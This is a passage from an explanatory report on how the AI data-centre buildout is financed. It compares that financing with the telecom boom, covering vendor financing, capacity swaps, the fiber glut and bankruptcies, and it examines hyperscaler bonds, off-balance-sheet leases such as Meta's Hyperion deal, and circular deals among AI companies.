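Equipment makers provided some of the money through vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to its customers so that they can buy its products. Suppose Lucent, a large American equipment maker, lends a carrier $100 million and the carrier spends $65 million of it on Lucent equipment. Lucent reports $65 million of revenue, even though the cash came from its own loan. If the carrier later defaults, Lucent can lose the whole $100 million after reporting the sale.

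The 65 percent in this example comes from Lucent's contract with Winstar. Judge Dolores Sloviter (2009), in *In re Winstar Communications*, an appeals court opinion, described the relationship in detail:

1. In October 1998, Lucent gave Winstar a $2 billion credit line to build its network. Winstar had to buy 65 percent of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70 percent after that, or pay a surcharge.
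2. By May 2000, Winstar had borrowed about $1.2 billion. It repaid Lucent with the bank loan and money from other investors. Lucent then opened a second line, from which Winstar could borrow up to $1 billion at a time.
3. In September 2000, Lucent needed more sales before its financial year ended. It got Winstar to buy $135 million of software, of which less than $20 million was of any value to Winstar.
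4. In December 2000, Winstar borrowed $200 million from Siemens, one of Lucent's competitors. Lucent threatened to stop lending unless it received the proceeds, and Winstar paid it $188 million.
5. In April 2001, Winstar missed a $75 million payment to Lucent. It filed for bankruptcy two days later with almost $5 billion of debt, according to Washington Technology's *Court OKs Winstar Sale* (2001).

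If Winstar had followed the purchase rule exactly, it would have spent roughly $800 million of the first $1.2 billion on Lucent's own products and services. It probably spent less than that, because Lucent financed more equipment from other makers than the contract required.

By the time of the software deal, the arrangement was far from ordinary lending. Lucent first proposed a $25 million sale, and the amount grew about fivefold in less than nine days. When Winstar's executives objected that they were out of money, Lucent agreed to give Winstar credits that would fall due before the payment for the software, so that Winstar would have the cash. On average, Winstar bought eight times as much from Lucent in the last month of a quarter as in other months, and some of the goods never left Lucent's warehouse.

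The bankruptcy court found that Lucent had used Winstar to inflate its own revenue, rejecting Lucent's argument that it had only driven a hard bargain with a customer that wanted its money. Sloviter's court agreed that Lucent had to return the $188 million. Lucent also conceded that it had accounted for the software sale improperly. The SEC, the US securities regulator, included the sale in a case that accused Lucent of $1.1 billion in accounting fraud, though it valued the software at $125 million.

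Lucent got back its first $1.2 billion, but the money came from banks and other investors, who then bore the risk.

As with the Union Pacific and Crédit Mobilier, a company's own money came back to it. Critics see a similar circular flow of money in today's deals among AI companies.

Winstar was an extreme case, but many suppliers lent to their customers. Lucent had extended $8.1 billion of credit when the boom ended, according to InternetNews' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel*. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reported that Nortel, a Canadian competitor, had promised its customers $4.1 billion in financing at the end of 2000, and that Cisco had about $2 billion available. Nortel extended $150 million to a carrier called NETtel, which soon went bankrupt. The highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million, equal to 14 percent of Nortel's credit alone.

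Together these commitments came to about $14 billion, a small amount compared with the industry's $1 trillion of debt. Vendor financing still mattered because it made demand for equipment look stronger than it was, and because when carriers failed, suppliers lost both their customers and the money they had lent them.

### Carriers that sold capacity to each other

Carriers could also create the appearance of demand by swapping capacity. A carrier with spare fiber could sell an indefeasible right of use, which is a long-term right to a particular strand or amount of capacity. In a swap, two carriers sold these rights to each other.

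If two carriers each sell the other $100 million of network capacity for 20 years, the payments cancel out. But if each counts its sale as revenue immediately and spreads the cost of its purchase over the 20 years, each reports $95 million of profit in the first year, before other costs. Qwest, a Denver carrier, made many of these deals. Accounting rules generally required it to spread the revenue over the life of the contract too, or not to count it at all.

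According to the SEC (2004), Qwest's managers knew by mid-1999 that ordinary sales would not meet the growth they had promised investors. They made up the shortfall by selling rights to Qwest's fiber, which the company had called its "principal asset," and turned to swaps when buyers became scarce. The Register (2002) reported that Qwest later removed $950 million of swap revenue from its accounts for 2000 and 2001.

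The SEC accused Qwest of fraudulently recording more than $3.8 billion of revenue, including some from equipment sales. Qwest paid a $250 million penalty without admitting or denying the charges. At Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide fiber network, employee Roy Olofson alleged that the company had booked $150 million of "cash revenue" from another carrier, 360networks, without receiving any cash (Channel Futures, *Tricks of the Trade*).

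### Why capacity grew so much faster than traffic

Even if internet traffic had grown as fast as investors believed, it would have taken time to fill the long-distance networks, because it used only about 10 percent of their bandwidth at the end of 1997. Telephone calls used another 45 percent and were growing by about 10 percent a year. Companies' private data networks used the remaining 45 percent and were growing by about 40 percent a year. At those rates, and with internet traffic doubling every year, total demand would have grown about fourfold in four years.

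Carriers increased the length of fiber in American long-distance networks about fivefold in the same four years. That alone would have more than matched demand. Engineers had also learned to send many colors of light through one fiber, each carrying a separate stream of data. This technique, wavelength-division multiplexing, raised each fiber's capacity about 100-fold, so the networks' total potential capacity grew roughly 500-fold.

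By the end of 2002, according to the University of Minnesota slides, traffic on the American internet backbone averaged around 300 billion bits per second. A single fiber with 80 channels could carry 800 billion. Carriers still needed many fibers, because traffic ran between many cities and rose well above the average at busy times. But a carrier that needed more capacity on an existing route could usually add channels. Analysts said in eWeek's *Lambdas Bulk Up Lit Fiber* that this often cost only a fraction as much as lighting a comparable amount of dark (unused) fiber.

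Several companies built networks along the same routes. In Washington, D.C., they dug up so many streets that the mayor temporarily banned new trenches. The economist Shane Greenstein, then at Northwestern University, told Gerena that firms had invested heavily "in an uncoordinated way," each expecting huge demand. If fourteen carriers each build enough capacity to serve a fifth of the market, their combined capacity is almost three times what the market needs.

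Installing some of the unused fiber made sense. Digging the trench accounts for most of the cost of a new line, so builders put in extra strands they may not need for decades, as Compound Semiconductor's *Debate rages over fiber glut* points out. Digging a second or third trench along the same route was much harder to justify.

### How much of the fiber was in use?

The best-known figure for the share of installed American fiber in use is 2.7 percent, which Dreazen reported in 2002 using data from the research firm TeleGeography. The World Bank still cites his article. The investment bank Merrill Lynch gave a similar estimate of 3 percent in March 2001. Neither figure means that carriers had built 30 times as much fiber as they needed.

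In Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001), the editor Stephen Hardy asked Merrill's analysts what their 3 percent figure measured. It was the average share of available capacity that carried traffic. The figure excluded the backup capacity that carriers keep in case a line fails, about 40 percent of a typical network, and did not account for peaks, when data traffic might reach 20 times its average. Average use had been about 15 percent from 1985 to 1990, so by that standard the networks of 2001 were about five times too large for their traffic.

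The consulting firm TeleChoice denied that there was a glut. It studied 22 routes between the 12 largest American cities and found that carriers had lit 22 percent of the fibers, or about 150 of 690 on an average route, according to Channel Futures (2001). eWeek's *Study: Fiber Glut Running Out Fast* reported that the firm also found 63 percent of the routes at or near capacity. These results are compatible with a glut, because the equipment on the lit fibers could be almost full while most of the fibers were dark. A carrier could then expand by buying electronics instead of laying more cable.

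| Estimate | What it counts | Percent in use |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch, March 2001 | average use of available U.S. capacity | 3 |
| TeleChoice, late 2001 | lit fibers on 22 major U.S. routes | 22 |
| TeleGeography, 2002 | installed U.S. fiber | 2.7 |

Prices give clearer evidence of oversupply than any of these estimates. According to TeleGeography figures published by Gerena, a high-speed link between New York and Los Angeles cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002. The price fell by two thirds each year, so a carrier would have had to triple its capacity sales every year to keep its revenue constant. If its sales had only doubled, in line with internet traffic, its revenue would have fallen by a third.

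Better equipment would have lowered prices even if supply had matched demand, so the glut caused only part of the drop. But carriers had heavy debts and mostly fixed costs, so they cut prices to win customers, as the railroads had in the 1880s.

### The crash

Once revenue fell short of expectations and share prices dropped, carriers could no longer raise enough money to finish their networks or service their debts. 360networks, which filed for bankruptcy in June 2001, had led a group that spent an estimated $10 million on a fiber loop through downtown Bellevue, near Seattle. According to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002), the group never pulled cable through the whole loop, and none of 360networks' fiber there was lit.

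Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom filed that July, a few weeks after admitting that its accounts were false. It had recorded the fees it paid to use other carriers' lines as capital expenditure, which made its profits look larger. The first correction was $3.8 billion, and the total later reached about $11 billion. The fraud also made telecom investment in 2001 and early 2002 look slightly higher than it was, at least in company accounts.

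WorldCom's was the largest bankruptcy in American history at the time. The World Bank counts 23 telecom companies that failed in this wave.

Creditors' losses varied widely. WorldCom had a large working business, and most of its bondholders eventually received about 36 cents on the dollar in new securities, close to the long-run average of around 40 cents for defaulted corporate bonds. Winstar's operating assets sold for less than one cent per dollar of its debt. A half-finished network with few customers was worth very little when dozens of similar ones were for sale.

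The equipment makers suffered next. The amount of fiber installed worldwide grew by 48 percent in 2000 but fell by 10 percent in 2001, according to Lightwave's *After the fall*. By 2003, American carriers were investing about half as much as in 2000. Michael Powell, then chairman of the FCC, told the Senate in July 2002 that the industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and about $2 trillion of its stock market value.

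The 2001 recession was mild. It lasted from March to November, and GDP fell by less than 1 percent, but unemployment kept rising until June 2003, when it reached 6.3 percent. The fall in telecom investment contributed to the recession, but Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt after it had ended. The banking system remained stable, and most people kept their telephone and internet service while the carriers reorganized.

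### Who bought the networks?

IDT, a company that sold cheap international calls, bought most of Winstar's operating assets in December 2001 for $42.5 million. Winstar had listed almost $5 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy. In its press release, IDT (2001) compared the deal to the Dutch purchase of Manhattan for $24. The most valuable assets turned out to be radio licenses that had few uses at the time. IDT later spun them off into a company that Verizon bought for about $3.1 billion in 2018 because the frequencies suited its new 5G network.

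360networks built a cable across the Atlantic for $850 million, and its buyer paid $18 million, about 2 percent of the cost. The University of Minnesota slides put the capacity of the cable's lit fibers at 192 billion bits per second. Average internet traffic across the Atlantic was only 70 billion, which helps explain the low price. The new owner could cover the cable's running costs of $10 million a year while charging prices that would have ruined the original investors.

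Global Crossing agreed to sell 61.5 percent of itself to Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong and a Singaporean company for $250 million, which valued all of its equity at about $400 million. Hutchison withdrew in 2003 after American officials raised national security concerns, and the Singaporean company bought the stake alone. Larger and stronger companies eventually absorbed most of the survivors. Verizon bought what remained of WorldCom in 2006 for about $8.5 billion. Level 3, which had raised $500 million from Warren Buffett and other investors in 2002, bought several rivals and acquired Global Crossing in 2011.

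Mihir Kshirsagar argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that society gained from the telecom bust even though investors lost. Low capacity prices support this view. US LEC, a North Carolina carrier, expanded its network across 11 states by leasing cheap lines from struggling companies. But many homes and small businesses could not benefit at first because they had no fast connection to the long-distance networks. Gerena quoted one consultant who estimated that 96 percent of rural areas had no affordable high-speed access.

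The spare fiber also took longer to fill than optimists expected. Merrill Lynch's analysts thought in 2001 that carriers would need new capacity within about two years. In May 2005, *Why the Glut In Fiber Lines Remains Huge* (Young, 2005) reported that about 85 percent of American fiber was still dark and that carriers were using less than 5 percent of total capacity. So much fiber was unused even though internet traffic had grown about sevenfold between the end of 2000 and the end of 2003, by the University of Minnesota estimates.

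Carriers and large internet companies started using more of the old fiber over the following decade, as online video became popular, but the glut had no clear end date. When demand for new fiber recovered, much of it was in places the boom had missed. A 2014 report in the Lincoln Daily News found the fastest growth on local routes that ran directly to buildings. The companies of the 1990s had run out of money before they could build those routes.

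## How is the AI buildout financed, and which earlier boom does that resemble?

Few of the telecom carriers that failed ever earned enough to pay for their networks. The hyperscalers are among the most profitable companies in the world, but in 2026 their earnings did not cover the cost of the AI buildout. So they now also sell bonds and shares, and they rent data centers that other investors build with borrowed money.

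### When did spending overtake cash flow?

From January through September 2026, the five hyperscalers spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, more than their $542.9 billion of operating cash flow, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). Their capital spending had never before exceeded their cash flow in data going back to 2011. In the same months of 2025, they had $143.5 billion left over after capital spending.

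The companies also paid their shareholders $50.6 billion in dividends and share buybacks, so they needed about $65 billion from reserves, lenders or new shareholders. They would have needed far more if they had not cut buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion.

Simone Lenzu of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dates the change earlier. In *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics post, Lenzu wrote that in the third quarter of 2025 the largest technology firms spent more than they earned from operations for the first time. Lenzu does not specify which firms this covers, but elsewhere in the post counts Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Oracle as the major AI firms. That group includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were losing money, and leaves out Microsoft, which has the most cash to spare. The five hyperscalers had such a large surplus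 over the first nine months of 2025 that a shortfall in the third quarter is unlikely.

The change appears later if Oracle is excluded. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculated that the other four companies still had $62 billion left over in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. The more recent period includes the end of 2025, when the companies were spending less.

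In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft was the only one of those four to take in more cash than it spent, with $58 billion coming in and $39 billion going out. Amazon took in $42.4 billion and spent $77.3 billion, according to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026). Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than it took in, and Meta had its first shortfall in more than a decade. None of them is close to running out of money. Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026).

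The gap will probably widen. Jim Fontanelli of the research firm Arete expects the same four companies to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). His spending total already looks low. The companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Together, that would be more than $1.7 trillion a year before Fontanelli's forecast ends.

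### The bonds of 2026

The five hyperscalers sold less than $17 billion of bonds in the United States in 2024, $93.3 billion in 2025 and $182 billion in the first ten months of 2026 (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*). Amazon alone sold $37 billion in March.

On October 29, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first US bond sale since 2017. It still expects its cash flow to exceed its capital expenditure through June 2027 (Azhar, 2026, *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says*), so it is borrowing to preserve its cash. By Moltzen's count, Microsoft and three other companies raised $50 billion and 15 billion euros for the buildout over the following week. Alphabet has also sold about $12.4 billion of new shares.

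Investors charge these companies very different rates. Microsoft pays 0.65 percentage points more than the U.S. government on its new ten-year bonds, down from 0.85 points in 2017. Lenders are more nervous about Oracle, and insuring $10 million of its debt against default costs about $275,000 a year, compared with $116,000 for Meta's, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* ("Microsoft enters the bond market for the first time in nine years", 2026). If lenders recovered 40 percent of their money after a default, the cost of insuring Oracle's debt would imply a default risk of roughly 4.6 percent a year. The true risk is probably lower, because insurers also charge for bearing it.

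### Borrowing beyond bonds

A hyperscaler that sells bonds owes the money itself, and the debt appears on its balance sheet. It can also rent a data center from a developer or joint venture, which borrows most of the cost of building it and repays the loan from the rent. The lender may be a private credit fund, which lends investors' money instead of bank deposits. Banks and developers can also pool loans or rents and sell claims on them to investors, which is called securitization.

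Smaller cloud companies often borrow against their AI chips. Aircraft lenders use a similar arrangement, but Van Nieuwerburgh points out that AI chips lose value much faster than aircraft.

| Kind of financing | Who owes the money | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | the hyperscaler | $182 billion sold in the U.S., January–October 2026 |
| Leases | the hyperscaler, as rent | $969 billion of future payments, end of 2025 |
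| Private credit | usually a project company | $200 billion |
| Securitization | a pool of loans or rents | $60 billion |
| Loans against chips | specialist cloud companies | $35 billion |

The last three figures come from an analysis that Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, published in 2026. Its author estimated the private credit figure because nobody reports a total. The rows also overlap, since a hyperscaler's rent may repay a private credit fund.

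In 2025, Morgan Stanley projected that hyperscalers' new computing capacity would cost about $2.9 trillion over 2025–2028, and that outside investors would provide more than half of the money. About 60 percent of the total would be equity, including the hyperscalers' own cash. The rest would be debt: $800 billion of private credit, $200 billion of corporate bonds and $150 billion of securitized and similar debt.

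The five hyperscalers sold about $275 billion of bonds in the United States in less than two years, already more than Morgan Stanley's 2025 projection for corporate bonds over four years. Some of that money may have repaid old debt or funded things other than the AI buildout. Still, a larger share of their new borrowing is on their balance sheets than the projection implied.

Leverage on the buildings is higher than the 60–40 split suggests. Hyperscalers spend much of their own money on computers, while outside lenders mostly finance construction and power. Van Nieuwerburgh therefore estimates leverage on the buildings and power equipment at 70 to 80 percent. At Hyperion, it is about 90 percent.

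### How the Hyperion deal works

Hyperion is a campus of about 2 GW that Meta will use in Louisiana. At the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus, the buildings and power supply for 2 GW would come to about $26 billion and the computers to another $56 billion. The $30 billion deal therefore seems to cover the campus but not the chips. He describes these steps:

1. Meta started the project as its sole owner, then sold 80 percent of it to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion.
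2. In October 2025, the two companies' joint venture, Beignet, borrowed about $27 billion by selling bonds that mature in 2049.
3. Meta agreed to rent the whole campus from 2029, when it should open, under five successive four-year leases. The rent will repay the bonds.
4. Meta may give up all or part of the campus at the end of each lease. Beignet would then offer that part for sale.
5. If the sale brings in less than an agreed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. This promise is called a residual value guarantee.

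To take an example with invented amounts, suppose Meta leaves in 2037, when the agreed minimum is $20 billion, and the campus sells for $12 billion. Meta would pay the $8 billion difference. The real guarantee covers the first 16 years and has a cap that declines over time, according to the blogger kendoble's *$27 Billion in Off-Balance-Sheet Exposure Lives in a Footnote* (2026). Those years include all four dates on which Meta could decline to renew. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts the guarantee at $28 billion.

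The guarantee explains why the rating agency Standard & Poor's rated Beignet's bonds only one notch below Meta's own. Investors are relying more on Meta's ability to pay than on the value of a campus in rural Louisiana.

Beignet pays 6.58 percent interest on its $27 billion of bonds, at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid to borrow directly. In his slides for Markus' Academy, Van Nieuwerburgh puts the difference at 1.2 points. Each point adds $270 million a year. Meta will pay the extra cost through higher rent, and he estimates that it will total more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds.

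In his view, Meta accepts this cost to keep the debt off its balance sheet. Investors value Meta like a fast-growing software company, and a large visible debt might lower its credit rating and share price. The extra interest also gives Meta some flexibility, because the guarantee shrinks over time and Meta can leave in later years at a lower maximum cost. It could not do that if it had borrowed the money itself.

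### What happens if the campus loses value?

Van Nieuwerburgh's slides give more exact amounts of $27.3 billion of debt on $30.4 billion of assets. That leaves $3.1 billion for the owners, of which Blue Owl paid $2.5 billion for its 80 percent stake. The table shows how a fall in the assets' value affects the owners and lenders, before any payment from Meta under the guarantee.

| Fall in value | Value of campus, $ billion | Left for owners, $ billion | Lenders' shortfall, $ billion |
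|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30.4 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 5 percent | 28.9 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 percent | 27.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 20 percent | 24.3 | 0 | 3.0 |

If Meta had owned the campus at its own leverage of 25 percent, a 10 percent fall in its value would have cost the owners 13 percent of their stake instead of nearly all of it.

These losses exist only on paper while Meta stays and pays rent. The bonds run until 2049, so Beignet, unlike some railroads in 1873, does not have to find new lenders every few years. According to Xu, the rent is about 1.15 times the debt payments, so it could fall by about 13 percent before Beignet missed a payment. The owners and lenders would risk losing money if Meta left and could not honor its guarantee.

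### Why Meta doesn't record the debt

Three accounting rules keep Hyperion's obligations off Meta's balance sheet. Meta owns only 20 percent of Beignet, so it doesn't have to include Beignet's debt with its own. A tenant records a lease only when it can start using the building, which for Hyperion means 2029. Even then, it counts renewals only if it is reasonably certain to renew. A company records a guarantee like Meta's only if it will probably have to pay.

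Van Nieuwerburgh called the result a "probability vacuum" in the October interview that Xu transcribed. Suppose Meta thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it will renew in 2033. Renewal is not certain enough for Meta to record the later rent, and leaving is not likely enough for it to record the guarantee. Meta therefore records neither, even though it will have to either renew or leave.

His claim in the March draft that one of the two liabilities is certain to come due is slightly too strong. Meta would owe nothing if it left and the campus sold for more than the guaranteed minimum. But Meta is most likely to leave when it has too much computing capacity. Other companies would probably have too much then as well, so the campus would be hard to sell at a good price.

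Van Nieuwerburgh wants the US accounting standards body to review its rules, and he wants regulators to require more disclosure than companies now give in footnotes. He doesn't accuse Meta of breaking any rules.

Hyperion is one of many such commitments. The rating agency Moody's found that, as of the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers had agreed to pay $969 billion in future rent on data centers. Of that, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet begun and so did not appear on their balance sheets. The $662 billion equaled 113 percent of the five companies' debt as Moody's measures it, according to Shaping Tomorrow.

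Counting those leases as debt would more than double the total. That somewhat overstates the difference, because Moody's added up many years of future rent without discounting it, and $1 of rent due in 2040 is a smaller burden than $1 of debt today.

The commitments have probably grown since then. Fitzgerald notes that at the end of September 2026, Alphabet alone reported $152 billion of obligations, including leases that had not begun. It had also agreed to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years. Moltzen writes that the Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion of leases and guarantees that companies in the buildout don't show as debt. That figure includes more than leases, so it doesn't mean Moody's total tripled in a year.

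### How AI companies finance one another

Chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers also invest in and buy from one another. For example, a chipmaker might buy $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, which then pays a cloud company $10 billion for computing. If the cloud company spends $7 billion of that on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker gets back $7 billion of its own investment as revenue.

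Real deals vary more than this. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy, through early 2032, up to $6.3 billion of any data center capacity that CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, could not sell. The agreement made it easier for CoreWeave to borrow and buy more chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a guarantee of up to $29 billion from the chip company Broadcom for loans secured by chips for Anthropic.

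Customers can also act as lenders by prepaying. CoreWeave's customers paid it $2.1 billion in advance for computing in the third quarter of 2026, more than its operating cash flow, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). Interest took $846 million, or 23 percent, of CoreWeave's $3.66 billion in revenue that quarter.

Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells it computing power. In January 2026, Microsoft reported that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of the $625 billion its cloud customers had agreed to spend. By September, that backlog had reached $677 billion. Much of it depends on OpenAI's ability to keep raising money, but lenders may treat it as evidence of strong demand.

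These deals resemble the vendor financing of the 1990s, except that Lucent's customers had to repay their loans, while a developer does not have to repay a chipmaker that has bought its shares. The guarantees for CoreWeave and Anthropic are closer to Lucent's loans, because they help a borrower get loans from other lenders, which it must repay.

Circular financing can still reflect real demand, because cloud companies install the chips and developers use them to serve customers who have no part in the deals. But the investment firm PIMCO says such financing is "not a guarantee of future demand." If a developer's revenue from customers doesn't cover the computing it buys, it can keep buying only as long as investors fund the difference.

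### AI beside the earlier booms

The table sets AI's financing beside that of the three earlier booms.

| | Railroads | Highways | Telecom | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | mainly bondholders, many of them European | drivers, through taxes | shareholders, bondholders and banks | hyperscalers from cash flow, plus outside investors |
| Leverage | probably well over half | almost none | often high; up to three quarters at Winstar | 25 percent at Meta; 70 to 90 percent on buildings |
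| Length of debt and life of asset | long bonds, long-lived track | no long-term debt | bonds of about ten years, fiber that lasts decades | long bonds, long-lived buildings, chips that last four to six years |
| Supplier lending | builders often took payment in stocks and bonds | none | about $14 billion from three equipment makers | guarantees and share purchases; no reliable total |
| State support | land grants and some federal loans | full public funding | favorable rules, little money | state and local tax breaks |
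| Visibility of debts | bonds public, accounts often unreliable | public | debts mostly visible, some revenue false | bonds visible, many leases and guarantees only in footnotes |

Until 2025, hyperscalers financed AI construction more like the highway program than the railroad or telecom booms, paying for most of it with revenue from their existing businesses. They now rely less on that revenue, although it still covers most of the cost.

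Projects such as Hyperion look more like railroads. Their owners put in little money, and long-term bonds that depend on a single property cover most of the cost. The Union Pacific's insiders also used a separate company, Crédit Mobilier, to get around limits on what the railroad could do openly, but they took large profits for themselves. Meta's insiders have no comparable way to profit at shareholders' expense from Beignet, the separate company used to finance Hyperion.

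CoreWeave is closest to the telecom carriers. It borrows heavily to build before its customers pay, and it depends on help from its main supplier. Oracle falls between CoreWeave and Microsoft. It has a large existing software business but much weaker credit than Microsoft.

### Do strong tenants make AI safer than telecom?

The best reason to expect a better outcome than in telecom is that the largest borrowers are very profitable. Since the end of 2024, the hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion and their annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation by $323 billion, according to *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建* ("Technology giants sell a trillion in bonds to build AI infrastructure", 2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The telecom companies Winstar and 360networks never had comparable earnings. However, the comparison slightly favors the hyperscalers because it leaves out leases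 and because earnings before depreciation exclude the cost of replacing old chips.

Most of the debt also falls due far in the future. The investment vehicles that failed in 2007 and 2008 had bought long-term mortgages with money they had to borrow again every few months. Van Nieuwerburgh said in October that data center deals mostly match long-term debt with long-term assets, as Hyperion does. Arun, an analyst who had worried that many data center loans would fall due at once, is now less concerned because of deals like Hyperion. But according to PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026), he still sees a mismatch where companies borrow against chips that lose value faster than the leases on them run out.

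A financially strong tenant is less reassuring to developers and their lenders if it can leave. Hyperscalers own many of their data centers, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects them to move work from rented buildings to their own if demand falls. Developers and their lenders would then lose income while the hyperscalers stayed profitable. A residual value guarantee like Meta's protects lenders from this loss, but an ordinary short lease doesn't protect the landlord.

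Strong tenants also depend on weaker customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit ratings, and Van Nieuwerburgh writes that they effectively rent the hyperscalers' creditworthiness. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* describes how this can create a feedback loop, in which a long contract with a developer raises a cloud company's value and allows the company to borrow and build more. If investors doubt the contract, the company's value and its ability to borrow fall together. Some telecom carriers had the same problem when their share prices dropped.

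On the evidence so far, the hyperscalers are much safer borrowers than the telecom carriers were. Hidden leases make them look less indebted than they are, but Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could probably cover the losses from a large mistake with their other earnings. Companies such as CoreWeave, and developers whose tenants can leave cheaply, do resemble the telecom carriers.

Most of the projected buildout still has no financing, however. On Van Nieuwerburgh's path, companies would have to spend about $9.1 trillion from 2027 through 2032. The five hyperscalers' operating cash flow is running at about $725 billion a year. The table shows how much of the $9.1 trillion that cash flow could cover at different growth rates if the companies spent all of it on American data centers.

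| Annual growth in cash flow | Total cash flow, 2027–2032, $ trillion | Left for others to finance, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| 15 percent | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| 20 percent | 8.6 | 0.5 |

The actual gap would be larger, because the companies also build abroad and pay dividends. If their earnings grow by 30 percent a year through 2029, as 中财网 forecasts, they would be able to finance nearly everything themselves within a few years. If earnings grow by 10 percent a year, outside investors would have to provide at least $2.9 trillion. That is nearly three times the telecom industry's total debt when it crashed, before adjusting for inflation.

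## Will AI data centers be used, and how long will they last?

The owners of AI data centers will recover their money only if customers pay for enough computing before the equipment becomes obsolete. About two thirds of the cost goes to computers that may last four to six years, so the revenue has to arrive much sooner than it did for railroads or fiber networks. AI revenue is growing very fast but is still far too small to pay for the buildout.

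### How much are customers paying?

Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and had an operating loss of nearly twice that. By the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, as Peck reported in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (2026). Microsoft's AI business was running at $37 billion a year in March, up 123 percent in twelve months, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). These figures can't simply be added together, because AI developers spend much of their revenue on computing from hyperscalers, which count it as revenue again.

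Microsoft's AI revenue was growing faster than its capital expenditure, which rose by 69 percent in the nine months to March. But it invested $80 billion in those nine months, more than twice what its AI business was bringing in per year. Telecom carriers had a different problem at the end of their boom, when prices fell faster than traffic grew.

Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, economists at Stanford, found that the five hyperscalers and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have spent nearly $1 trillion more since 2024 than they have earned from AI. Some gap is normal during construction, since a data center that opens this year should earn money for several years. But much of the spending goes on chips that lose their value after about five years, so the economists think the companies have little time left to close the gap.

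Peck says they found that AI revenue would have to triple or quadruple every year for a decade, starting next year, for the investment to pay off. Tripling every year for ten years would multiply revenue about 59,000 times, so they probably mean that revenue must reach three or four times its current level next year and stay at least that high. Their calculation assumes that the cost of capital won't rise much, but interest rates are going up.

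Goldman Sachs found in September that the hyperscalers' AI revenue was still too low to break even on their capital expenditure, but it is more confident that they will eventually earn a return. Cummings also expects AI to produce trillions of dollars in profits, "just not in this super-accelerated timeline." They disagree mostly about when the returns will come, which matters more for AI than it did for the railroads because AI equipment wears out sooner.

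### Are the data centers full?

Little direct evidence shows how much of their capacity data centers use. In July, *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet* (Bazilian, 2026) listed utilization and cash generation among the market signals that remained unresolved. Prices, orders and surveys give some indirect evidence.

Computing equipment was scarce in the first half of 2026. Chip costs rose by about 50 percent in the first quarter, according to *AI capex cycle*, a report by the German insurer Allianz. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a July note for the Federal Reserve by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), said that fast memory was becoming a bottleneck. A glut would normally push prices down, but these prices reflect demand from data center builders, who can misjudge demand from their own customers. Allianz noted that infrastructure orders depend only partly on how quickly businesses adopt AI.

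Rental prices reflect actual use more closely. In its May stock market filing, SpaceX used a rate of $3.33 an hour for one AI chip from a specialist cloud company. A single price doesn't show whether rents are rising or falling, but it lets us estimate how full a data center needs to be.

At the end of March, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's cloud business reported a combined $1.64 trillion that customers had contracted to pay them in the future, more than twice what the five hyperscalers planned to invest in 2026. But some of these customers, including OpenAI, which accounts for a large share of Microsoft's backlog, can pay only if investors keep funding them.

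AI use is also rising quickly. Christian Nolting, an investment chief at Deutsche Bank, said in August that worldwide use of tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, had grown nearly 20-fold in a year, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

Adoption by ordinary businesses is slower. Soto and colleagues found that adoption was rising, with large firms generally ahead of small ones, but that firms that had adopted AI mostly used it lightly. One reason is that a company has to connect AI to its own systems and change how people work, which can cost much more than the AI itself.

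In experiments, AI consistently helps people complete particular tasks faster. Yet Soto and colleagues saw no clear change in productivity trends, even in industries such as finance and information, where AI should help most. The gains may still come. Electrification took about 40 years to spread from the power industry to manufacturing and services, but a wait that long would span about eight generations of AI computers.

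### When does cheaper AI leave computers idle?

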